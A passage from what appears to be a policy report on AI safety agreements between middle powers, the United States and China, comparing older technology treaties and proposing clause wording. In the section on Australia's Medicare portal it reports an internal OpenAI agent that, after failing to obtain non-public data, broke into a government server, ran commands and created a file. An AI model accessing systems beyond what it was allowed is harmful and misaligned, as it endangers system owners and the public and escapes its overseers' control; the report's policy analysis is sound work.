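War on the Rocks describes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to share information and avoid stumbling into a conflict. On this reading, it is not a serious flaw that the arrangements lack enforcement and verification and leave both sides free to build what they like. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Channels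 built for one danger can also carry warnings about another. The two countries extended their related risk-reduction centres to cyber crises in 2013, and President Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference. But such measures are easy to drop, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

The AI channel has a weakness that the 1963 hotline did not, because governments knew what their own missiles were doing but may not know what their companies' models have done. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so Washington could have a working line but no incident information to send.

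The channel also depends on trade relations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures over the American chip rule of November. Bessent may have kept chips out of the proposal, but a dispute about them could still stop the meetings at which officials discuss it.

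Sheehan sees value in the talks even if they produce no binding promises. American officials can't take Chinese assurances on trust, but in a long technical discussion they can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Each government would then have less reason to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win the race.

### Copying the channel, hosting it or receiving its notices

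A middle power could copy the channel fairly easily. Suppose an AI agent on a Chinese company's servers breaks into a South Korean power company. Seoul would have to decide within hours whether the Chinese state had attacked it or a commercial system had gone wrong, and an early message from Beijing could prevent a serious mistake. The two governments would need a contact on each side who answers at night and a short list of events to report. Britain's dialogue with China already has chairs and includes several of the ministries that such a channel would need.

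Beijing would have weaker reasons to use such a line with a middle power than with Washington, because it doesn't fear an accidental nuclear war with Brazil or Canada. Its gain would be mainly commercial, since foreign banks and hospitals will buy Chinese AI more readily if their governments expect to hear about its failures. That may be enough for Beijing to report a fault that a company has already fixed, but probably not one that embarrasses a ministry.

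A middle power can host talks between the United States and China, though it gains less from hosting official talks than it might hope. Switzerland provided the venue in 2024, but this year's meetings took place in the United States and China, and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. Scientists need a host more than officials do. Asia Society says that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Unofficial meetings have partly filled the gap. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about the gravest risks, have met at Ditchley Park in England, in Venice and in Beijing. An institute in Singapore or London could go further and invite testers from both countries to run the same evaluation on an open-weight model, so that neither side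 had to reveal secrets. The host's own testers would also learn from the work.

A middle power would find it much harder to receive the notices that the superpowers send each other. China could not pass Washington's message about a vulnerability in an American model to Malaysia without damaging the channel between the superpowers. A middle power would have to ask each sender for its own notices, and an American ally has the stronger case in Washington. But the channel is for national security incidents, so many messages would be secret, and an ally might get only a late summary. The channel would also leave out ordinary failures that harm patients or customers without threatening a war.

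### The price of dealing with both

The United States may penalise a middle power that signs an agreement with China. The draft State Department letter on rival initiatives and the third-country clauses in American trade deals suggest what the American objections would be. The penalty could be informal. For example, officials could take longer to process a chip licence application without mentioning the Chinese agreement.

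The risk is greatest for an institute that holds unreleased American models. If UK AISI exchanged staff with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Anthropic and OpenAI would want to know what those staff could see, and the White House would have another reason to make Britain wait. Britain sensibly ran its dialogue with China through the Foreign Office rather than the institute. A government can also limit an agreement with China to Chinese models, open weights and incidents, and show Washington the draft before signing.

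Beijing may ask for chips or chipmaking machines in return for safety commitments. Sheehan advises the United States to refuse if China offers to do more on safety in exchange for looser export controls, because a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do the work badly. The Netherlands, which controls exports of the machines China most wants, should expect a similar offer. Sheehan's argument is strong against a promise to test models carefully, since outsiders can hardly see how carefully anyone tests. It is weaker against a promise to give notice before release, because the partner can check whether the notice came first. Even so, the Netherlands would lose far more in its relations with Washington than it would gain by trading machines for notices.

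The more common problem is that the text serves only as publicity. When France signed in 2024, Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance* (2024) presented the declaration as a model for other European countries and a challenge to American dominance in AI. A middle power that can offer something Beijing values, such as a leader's visit or praise for a Chinese initiative, should withhold it until the text gives a named Chinese agency a task and a date.

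Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said that China opposes dividing countries along ideological lines and forming "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025) calls AI an "international public good". This position has substance, since Chinese companies have given away models that any country can run, while the American chip rule of November restricts data centres in countries that had no say in it. China also has an interest in making the argument, because it is the main target of American export controls and would gain if the groupings behind them weakened. It promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, and is considering limits on the open releases that make its claim persuasive. The State Department says that Pax Silica is not meant to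 isolate any country.

A middle power can hold Beijing to its stated position by asking for a sentence in the agreement that leaves both sides free to cooperate with anyone else on AI safety. China could not easily refuse, and the sentence would also help the middle power answer a complaint from Washington.

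## What older bilateral technology agreements show

Most bilateral texts on AI are too recent to have been seriously tested. Governments have much longer experience with agreements on nuclear energy, aircraft, medicines, rocket launches and electronic evidence, some of which have been through accidents, changes of government and open disputes. In each of these fields, domestic law withholds something valuable, such as an export licence or a safety certificate, until certain conditions are met, usually through an agreement. If those laws made the older agreements effective, a middle power should want a similar law for AI.

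### Nuclear cooperation and the nine criteria

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies may not export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel to a country that has no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Act sets nine criteria for such an agreement, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, explain. A partner without nuclear weapons has to accept that:

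1. safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that can detect diversion to weapons, stay on transferred material and equipment permanently;
2. the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to all its peaceful nuclear activities;
3. it may not use anything it receives for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose;
4. the United States may demand everything back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement;
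5. it may not pass anything on without American consent;
6. it must protect nuclear material against theft;
7. it needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb;
8. it needs approval in advance to store plutonium or highly enriched uranium;
9. the same conditions apply to anything it makes with sensitive American technology.

These are mainly security provisions, meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons rather than reactor accidents. Congress was the main force behind them. It tightened the Act in 1978, four years after India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied.

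The law applies such conditions at two stages. Congress first has 90 days in session to review an agreement. An agreement that meets all nine criteria can take effect unless Congress passes a law against it. If the president wants to exempt the partner from any of the criteria, Congress must vote to approve the agreement. Each export then needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must check the conditions again. The president must end exports to a non-nuclear state that explodes a nuclear device or materially violates its safeguards agreement. He can waive this rule, but Congress can overrule the waiver.

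IAEA inspectors, who work for neither government, do most of the checking. AI has no comparable body.

A Section 123 agreement permits nuclear trade but does not oblige anyone to sell, and a partner can wait years for trade to begin. The United States and China reached an agreement in 1985, but Congress barred exports until the president certified that China would use them peacefully. Congress then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and the two countries could not begin to carry out the agreement until March 1998. India needed special Acts of Congress in 2006 and 2008 because it has nuclear weapons and does not accept safeguards on all its facilities. No American company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

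Japan obtained a more dependable arrangement in 1988. Since 1978 it had needed American approval for each shipment of spent nuclear fuel to Europe for reprocessing. When the two governments revised their agreement, the United States gave advance consent for 30 years. UK AISI is now in roughly the same position as Japan before 1988, because Washington can object to its testing each time a new model appears. Advance consent for a named institute would remove much of that uncertainty.

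### What the UAE gave up in 2009

The UAE accepted more than the Act required. In Article 7 of its agreement, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, even with equipment from other suppliers. It had announced this policy in 2008 because it planned to buy its fuel abroad. Senior members of Congress objected that an earlier draft would not reliably prevent enrichment, so the negotiators turned the policy into an obligation.

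The UAE also had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before it could receive American exports. The Protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared sites. No earlier American agreement had included this condition, according to *Senate Hearing 111-331*.

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The United States must pay fair market value for anything it takes back. It must also consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if not, try to give the UAE time to correct it. The ban on enrichment and the other main duties continue after the agreement ends, for as long as usable American material or equipment remains in the country. If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards, American inspectors acceptable to the UAE could take over.

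The United States promised much less, agreeing only to "endeavor" to keep the UAE reliably supplied with fuel. Both governments have the right to stop cooperating after a serious violation, but the UAE supplies the United States with no reactors or fuel that it could withhold.

The Arms Control Association reported that critics also pointed out that the restriction does not apply to other potential suppliers, such as France. Article 7 forbids an enrichment plant no matter who builds it, but under this agreement only the United States could respond to a breach, and another supplier might continue to trade. Even so, the UAE needed American approval when it bought four reactors from South Korea, because the Korean design contains American technology. A country that buys AI servers from a non-American company is in a similar position if the servers contain American chips.

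The UAE has kept its promise for 17 years. This is only moderate evidence that the agreement's text is strong, because the UAE had already decided to buy its fuel abroad and so had little reason to break the promise.

### The Saudi terms of 2026

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and refused the two conditions that the UAE had accepted. In July 2026 the governments signed an agreement that included neither condition. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the legal basis for a multi-billion-dollar partnership lasting decades.

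| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Forbidden | Possible up to 5 percent after a two-year joint study and written agreement; up to 20 percent after a further study |
| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |
| Inspection of undeclared sites | Yes, under the Additional Protocol | Apparently not |
| Other inspection terms | American inspectors if the IAEA stops | Short-notice IAEA inspections at sites where the two countries work together |
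| American duty to supply enrichment technology | None; the agreement rules out such transfers | None |

American officials say that the special inspection terms more than make up for the missing Protocol, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, disagrees after reading the published documents. Its strongest point is that the special terms cover only the sites of joint work, whereas a secret weapons programme would be elsewhere. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) that Washington was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without the usual oversight. The administration replied in a memo, described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), that the agreement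 does not oblige the United States to transfer any such technology. Two side letters remain classified, so outsiders cannot fully judge the argument.

The two Gulf agreements are useful to compare because the same statute applied to both. Its nine criteria held even for a partner that Washington was eager to please, and Saudi Arabia still needs American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium. The ban on enrichment, by contrast, was only a policy, and a later administration dropped it.

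US law only weakly supported the Additional Protocol. Under a 2020 statute, before the president sends Congress the required assessment of an agreement with a country that lacks the Protocol, he must report how the agreement would serve American security. President Trump sent such a report in November 2025 and went ahead with the agreement. Marco Rubio had co-written a Senate bill that would have made both conditions compulsory for Saudi Arabia, but it failed. In 2026, as secretary of state, he co-signed the memorandum sent to Congress with an agreement that included neither condition.

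A day after the signing, Trump announced that the deal would take effect only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, and his press secretary said that otherwise "the deal is off", according to Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner*. The agreement contains no such condition. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, still expected the agreement to enter into force in December 2026 but warned that the new Democratic majorities in Congress could make it hard to carry out. They could pass a law attaching conditions to exports, as Congress did with China.

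The Saudi terms may also weaken the Emirati ones. In 2009 the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. The Arms Control Association thinks the UAE could now use that promise to reopen its agreement. Such a promise protects a middle power that accepts strict terms early, but it can also let one lenient deal lower the standard for a whole region.

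Section 123 has a basic limitation as a model for AI because it mainly puts duties on the buyer. A middle power that wants early access to models or warnings about incidents needs to put duties on the supplier. Nuclear material is also easier to control than software. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and the United States can take them back, but a government that returns model weights may have kept a copy. American licences for AI chips resemble nuclear export controls more closely, because chips are physical objects that pass through known suppliers.

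### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

In aviation, each side is both a buyer and a supplier, and their duties are more equal. Aircraft makers do not want every country to repeat the same tests, and regulators have too few engineers to do so. Under bilateral aviation safety agreements, regulators accept much of each other's certification work. American rules make such an agreement valuable because, without one, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot rely largely on a foreign regulator's findings to approve an aircraft built in that country.

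The United States and the EU signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008. Their regulators audit each other's systems and can examine unusual parts of a design more closely. Each side also keeps the power to act immediately against a safety risk.

The Boeing 737 MAX severely strained these arrangements. The FAA certified it in 2017, after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and the European regulator accepted the aircraft soon afterwards. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

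After the second crash, the FAA at first saw no reason to ground the aircraft. China grounded it the next day, the EU and Britain a day later, and Canada on 13 March. The FAA followed within hours of Canada, citing new evidence linking the two crashes, so it is uncertain how much the other regulators influenced its decision.

Foreign regulators' influence over the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service is clearer. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, but the European regulator did its own review and test flights and did not clear it until January 2021. The European regulator also got Boeing to commit to making the sensor system more resilient. Canada set some of its own conditions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

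The FAA also invited nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the UAE, to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. In October 2019 the review found that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked. Few middle powers have ever examined an American regulator's mistakes so closely, and the FAA allowed it because it needed other countries to trust its certificates again.

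The agreements survived, and under them European officials relied less on the FAA's findings and examined more of the American work themselves. Recognition had allowed one regulator's error to spread to many countries, but foreign regulators could correct it because they still had their own engineers and the legal power to ground an aircraft. A middle power that closed its testing institute because it trusted CAISI's results would lose that protection.

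The comparison with AI fails earlier, because CAISI, unlike the FAA, issues no certificate that Japan could recognise. Aircraft designs also change slowly and only with approval, whereas a developer can alter a hosted model overnight. Regulators cannot withdraw a downloaded open-weight model from use the way they can ground an aircraft.

### Inspections of medicine factories

In 1998, the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. They gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European inspectorates three years to assess one another. The regulators did not complete the assessments, so this part of the agreement never took full effect.

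Both sides had reason to try again because their inspectors were visiting many of the same factories in Europe and America while production was moving to India and China, where inspectors were needed more. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to rely on inspections by foreign authorities that it considered capable. From 2014 FDA staff observed audits of European inspectorates and assessed them country by country, while the EU assessed the FDA.

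The United States and the EU revised their agreement in 2017. The FDA recognised the first eight EU countries that November and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019. The process took about five years, even though both sides were wealthy, had experienced inspectors and used similar rules. The agreement initially left out some difficult products, including vaccines.

The arrangement was useful within a year. When the pandemic stopped most of the FDA's foreign inspections in March 2020, the agency could use European reports instead. Britain kept the benefit after leaving the EU by making its own agreement with the United States, which took effect in January 2021.

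For AI, the most helpful feature is that each side has to accept only the other's findings and still makes its own decisions. The FDA relies on a French inspector's report about a factory, but decides for itself whether Americans may buy the medicine. Similarly, Japan could accept that UK AISI measures models' cyber abilities competently without accepting a British view that a model is safe enough to release. The two countries' institutes could start with one subject and observe each other's tests before relying on them.

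However, testing methods for AI are much less settled than those for factories, where inspectors have had decades to agree on what a clean production line looks like. When the British and American AI safety institutes tested the same Claude model in 2024, only the British results showed a clear advance in cyber abilities. A five-year assessment would also last longer than UK AISI has existed, and the tests would change several times before it ended.

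### Launching American technology from Brazil

Brazil's launch site at Alcântara is just south of the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives rockets extra speed. But many commercial satellites contain American parts, and American export law requires strict protection of those parts at foreign launch sites. Without an agreement with the United States, Brazil could offer the site to only a small part of the market.

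Under the technology safeguards agreement it signed with the United States in March 2019, Brazil accepted controlled areas at its own launch centre. Both governments regulate entry to these areas, which contain restricted areas that only people authorised by the United States may enter. American officials can monitor how Brazil protects the equipment, and Brazil must hand back debris from a failed launch. Brazil also may not spend launch income on rockets that exceed international limits meant to stop the spread of long-range missiles. These are all security provisions that Washington wanted.

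An earlier version, signed in 2000, never got through Brazil's Congress. Opponents objected that a foreign government would control part of Brazilian territory, and that the text restricted spending on Brazil's own rockets. The 2019 version narrowed the spending restriction, and Congress approved it that autumn by a wide margin. Critics still saw the restricted areas as a loss of sovereignty. Local quilombola communities, founded by people who had escaped slavery, feared that a busier launch centre would push them off their land.

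The agreement gave Brazil American permission but, as with India's reactors, little business has followed so far. The South Korean company Innospace launched a test rocket from Alcântara in 2023, and its first attempt to reach orbit, in December 2025, failed soon after lift-off. The UK, Australia and New Zealand have nevertheless signed similar agreements, which suggests that governments will accept closed areas when the alternative is no American technology.

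Similar closed areas around a data centre for unreleased American models would be harder for the host to accept, because they might stay closed for decades, whereas a launch campaign lasts weeks. Brazil's first attempt suggests that a host government should involve its parliament before signing. The 2019 improvement also shows that Washington can soften terms that threaten approval. But Brazil did not use its favourable location to gain the right to inspect the American technology, and a host that wants to test models would have to negotiate for that access.

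### Electronic evidence and Apple's encryption

The US-UK agreement on electronic evidence comes closest to what a testing institute needs, since it helps a foreign government obtain something a private American company holds. Before the agreement, British police investigating a crime in Britain often wanted emails or messages stored by an American company, but an American privacy law prevented the company from giving the contents directly to a foreign government. The British had to ask the US government to obtain a court order, which could take many months.

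British officials lobbied Congress to change the law. The American government also wanted new legislation, because Microsoft had challenged a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American warrants can reach data that American companies store abroad, and it let the executive branch make agreements with foreign governments whose laws adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. Major technology companies supported the Act because it reduced the risk that obeying one country's order would break another country's law.

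The Act sets conditions for every agreement. Foreign orders must concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be open to review by a court or other independent authority. They may not target Americans. The attorney general must certify, with the secretary of state's consent, that the partner qualifies, and must renew the certification every five years. Congress has 180 days to block a new agreement.

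Britain signed its agreement with the United States in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022. British authorities now send orders directly to American companies. If a company thinks an order falls outside the agreement, it can object to the British authorities and then to the US government, which can declare that the agreement does not apply. The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had made 20,142 requests in about two years, while the United States had made 63. The agreement works in practice, and it is much more useful to Britain than to the United States.

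The CLOUD Act only removes the American prohibition on the companies answering the British orders. Any duty to comply comes from British law.

The dispute over Apple tested the limits of this arrangement. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into cloud backups that are encrypted so that even Apple cannot read them. According to press reports, the order covered users worldwide. Britain relied on its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 rather than on the agreement. Under the CLOUD Act, an agreement may neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it, so the negotiators had to leave open the most important question in the dispute.

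Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025 and challenged the order. Members of Congress called for changes to the US-UK agreement. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had government lawyers examine whether Britain had breached it. In August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Newspapers reported in October that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users. The agreement stayed in force throughout, but Britain used it about 320 times as often as the United States did, so a suspension would have hurt Britain far more.

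Congress could pass a similar law for AI testing. It would let American developers give unreleased models to the testing institutes of approved governments, despite any export controls, if those institutes met standards for security and confidentiality. Such a law would have protected British access against a legal ban like the one of June 2026. It would have helped less against the White House's reported request that September, since a company can agree to an informal request even when the law lets it refuse. If the partner government wanted to require access, it would also need its own law.

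An unreleased model is riskier to hand over than a suspect's emails, because a stolen model could help with thousands of cyber-attacks, while the emails are useful mainly in one investigation. Testers may also need weeks of help from the developer's engineers. Political support would be harder to win too. Companies supported the CLOUD Act because they already faced conflicting legal demands, but no foreign law yet puts American AI developers in that position over pre-release testing. If several middle powers passed such laws, developers would have more reason to ask Congress for an orderly way to comply.

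### Which side a domestic law binds

These cases partly support the idea that terms bind best when a statute requires an agreement before allowing export, recognition or access. The nuclear evidence is the strongest, because the terms written into the Act survived a policy change that removed the others. Brazil's case also fits, because American export law gave the country a strong reason to accept terms its Congress had once resisted.

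But a statute of this kind mainly binds the country that needs the technology it restricts. The UAE gave up enrichment and Brazil closed off part of its launch centre, while the United States promised only to "endeavor" or remained free not to supply anything. American law did not stop President Trump from adding a condition after the Saudi signing. If a middle power persuaded Congress to make AI exports depend on safety agreements, it might create new duties for itself and none for Washington.

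In the aviation case, the FAA opened its files to foreign experts and Boeing accepted European demands because foreign regulators' own laws allowed them to ban the MAX from their airspace. A middle power that wants something from the United States may therefore find its own statute more useful than an American one. It could, for example, require a recognised institute to test a frontier model before hospitals or power companies install it. An agreement with Washington would then benefit American developers, who could take one joint test instead of two separate ones.

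A statute is also not enough by itself. Even after Congress gave the FDA authority to rely on European inspectors, the agency needed years of observation before it trusted them. The CLOUD Act could not settle the dispute over encryption because Congress had deliberately kept that subject out of the agreements made under the act.

All five cases involve the United States, so they provide little evidence about what would bind China. Congress also tends to legislate on subjects it already cares about, and its lasting concern about nuclear weapons may be as good an explanation for the durability of the nine criteria as the statute itself. If so, an AI law passed without similar concern could be as easy to satisfy as the 2020 rule on the Additional Protocol, which required only one report from the president.

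A middle power can pass its own law without a vote in Washington. This would work best for countries with large markets and capable testers, while a small country acting alone might lose access to the AI model. In March 2019, dozens of countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within a few days, so neither Boeing nor Washington could treat the problem as one regulator's overreaction. Several middle powers could get some of the same effect by adopting the same testing requirement, even if each then negotiated its own agreement with the United States.

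## Drafting the safety clauses

A middle power drafting safety clauses has to settle six points in each one: who owes the duty, what triggers it, how long that party has to comply, who may see the information, what excuses noncompliance, and what happens after a breach. The AI texts signed so far leave most of these points open. A 2026 incident in Australia is a good test of any proposed wording because documents tabled in parliament record who knew about it and when.

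### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the case from the tabled emails and text messages, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. This happened early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

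OpenAI's security team had recorded the entry by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

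OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected strongly to the delay: "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). But no law had required OpenAI to report sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

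### Reaching the companies that hold the models

Since developers hold the models and usually learn of incidents first, an agreement between the two governments needs some way of reaching them.

| Route | Who must act | What it can deliver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to obstruct | US government | Freedom for a willing developer to give access or warnings | Nothing happens if the developer is unwilling |
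| Duty to legislate | The government that promises a bill, then developers | Compulsory tests or reports | The legislature may refuse |
| Licence condition | Exporter or data-centre operator | Monitoring and reports at sites with exported chips | Does not reach a model on the developer's servers at home |
| Memorandum or contract | Developer | Early access and direct warnings | A memorandum usually can't be enforced, and a US order can override a contract |

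The duty not to obstruct is the easiest to obtain, since Washington only has to leave a company alone. It should cover informal requests as well as legal orders, because the White House reportedly used an informal request to delay British testing in September 2026.

An American president can promise to send Congress a bill but cannot promise that it will pass. Some US states have adopted laws on incident reporting, but Lee and Hedlin note that the federal bills, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, have stalled. A middle power can promise more about its own legislation. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including compulsory reporting by a deadline it has not yet set. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would also create a regulator with the power to test models and impose penalties. Australia could offer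 to accept joint tests under that law in return for a US promise not to treat the law as a trade barrier.

Developers have already signed memoranda with several governments. Britain signed three in 2025, beginning with the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states that cooperation on risks "may include" a new information-sharing programme with UK AISI, so OpenAI could decline to set one up and still comply. Google DeepMind goes further in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), promising UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The memorandum does not specify whether that access comes before release, how long access to each model lasts, or over whom the institute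 has priority. Both the OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda state that they have no legal force.

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, published by the Australian Government (2026), was in force when the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute but has no term on incidents, so a similar text with OpenAI would not have produced an earlier warning. On the day of signing, Anthropic announced that it would share its findings on model risks and take part in joint evaluations, but the memorandum does not expressly promise either. Australian officials could reasonably have asked to include both commitments. Japan's agreement with Anthropic only covers exchanging information and good practice on evaluation methods, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025).

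A government that wants enforceable duties needs a contract with the developer and has to offer something in return. Australia could offer secure handling of models and protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, which Head Topics lists among the review's expected results.

### What the White House Accord supplies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, set up a team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Under the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI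 Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", something the Medicare agent had done three months earlier.

Lee and Hedlin point out that the Accord contains no duty to report to regulators and no deadline for reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. A foreign government has no standing to complain about a breach, because the companies made their promises to one another and to the White House.

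The Accord does create people and documents that a foreign contract could refer to. On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. If the companies meet these deadlines, a negotiator in February could ask each one to send its auditor's findings to Australia's AI Safety Institute within ten working days of the board committee receiving them.

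OpenAI has already linked outside assessments to the Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and offered them access to unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. This is far more access than any published memorandum with a middle power provides for.

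The United States is also still designing its reporting system. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, is working on ways to report breaches, cyber-attacks and other AI incidents to the government, and the group's first report is due around early February. A middle power would do well to ask now for a rule that reports concerning its territory also go to its own contact, because adding a recipient is easier before officials have settled the design.

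### Pre-release access

The weak and strong drafts below are illustrations and do not come from any government's text. Both use Australia and the United States as the parties.

Weak draft:

> The Participants intend to explore early access to advanced AI models, as appropriate.

Strong draft:

> (1) The United States shall not prevent, delay or discourage a developer from giving Australia's AI Safety Institute access to a covered model at least 20 working days before its release. (2) The Secretary of Commerce may postpone access once, for up to 10 working days, by giving Australia written notice of the specific security risk. (3) The Institute shall keep the developer's information confidential, but may warn the operator of any system the model endangers. (4) If the Institute has less than 20 working days of access before release, Australia may advise its public bodies not to use the model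 until testing is complete.

The weak draft creates no obligations. Under the strong draft, the US government has a duty as soon as a developer is willing to provide the model. The developer's duty to provide it should be in the contract and take effect when the company sets a release date. For a release on Monday 1 March 2027, testers in Canberra would need access from 1 February. If the Secretary of Commerce used the full postponement, they would start on 15 February and still have 10 working days before the release.

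The remedy in paragraph 4 is modest, but Australia can apply it without a tribunal or American cooperation. A developer that hopes to sell to Australian hospitals also has some reason to avoid it.

The contract should also define testers' access. Testers need a version close to the one the company will release, with safeguards reduced where the test requires it, and help from the developer's engineers. They also need records of the steps an agent took. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine how agents reach their goals as well as whether they do. A tester who checked only whether the Medicare agent found the figures would have judged it successful.

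### Sharing test results

Both institutes would owe this duty, and it would begin whenever either finished a test. The main obstacle is the confidentiality terms in their contracts with developers.

Weak draft:

> The institutes aim to share relevant findings, subject to national law and existing contracts.

Strong draft:

> 1. Each institute shall send the other its results on a covered model within 10 working days of completing a test, and within 24 hours if they reveal an urgent danger.
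> 2. In every new testing agreement, each institute shall seek the developer's permission to share results with the other institute.
> 3. The recipient may not pass the results on without the sender's consent.
> 4. If the results are classified or the developer refuses permission, the sender shall state that it tested the model and name the subject of the test.
> 5. If one institute withholds results for more than 60 days, the other may withhold results of its own.

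Paragraph 4 gives the partner information it can act on even when it cannot see the test results. If Australia learns that CAISI has tested a model's cyber abilities, it can ask the developer about them or run its own test. The consent rule matters because Australia also has a memorandum with Britain on sharing information about AI capabilities and risks, described in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). American officials will share less if they expect Australia to pass everything on to Britain.

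A duty to share results achieves little if the other side produces few. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at only $15 million, about a sixth of UK AISI's. A partner with money or staff could therefore offer to contribute to joint tests and ask for a fixed minimum number, perhaps two a year.

### Incident notification

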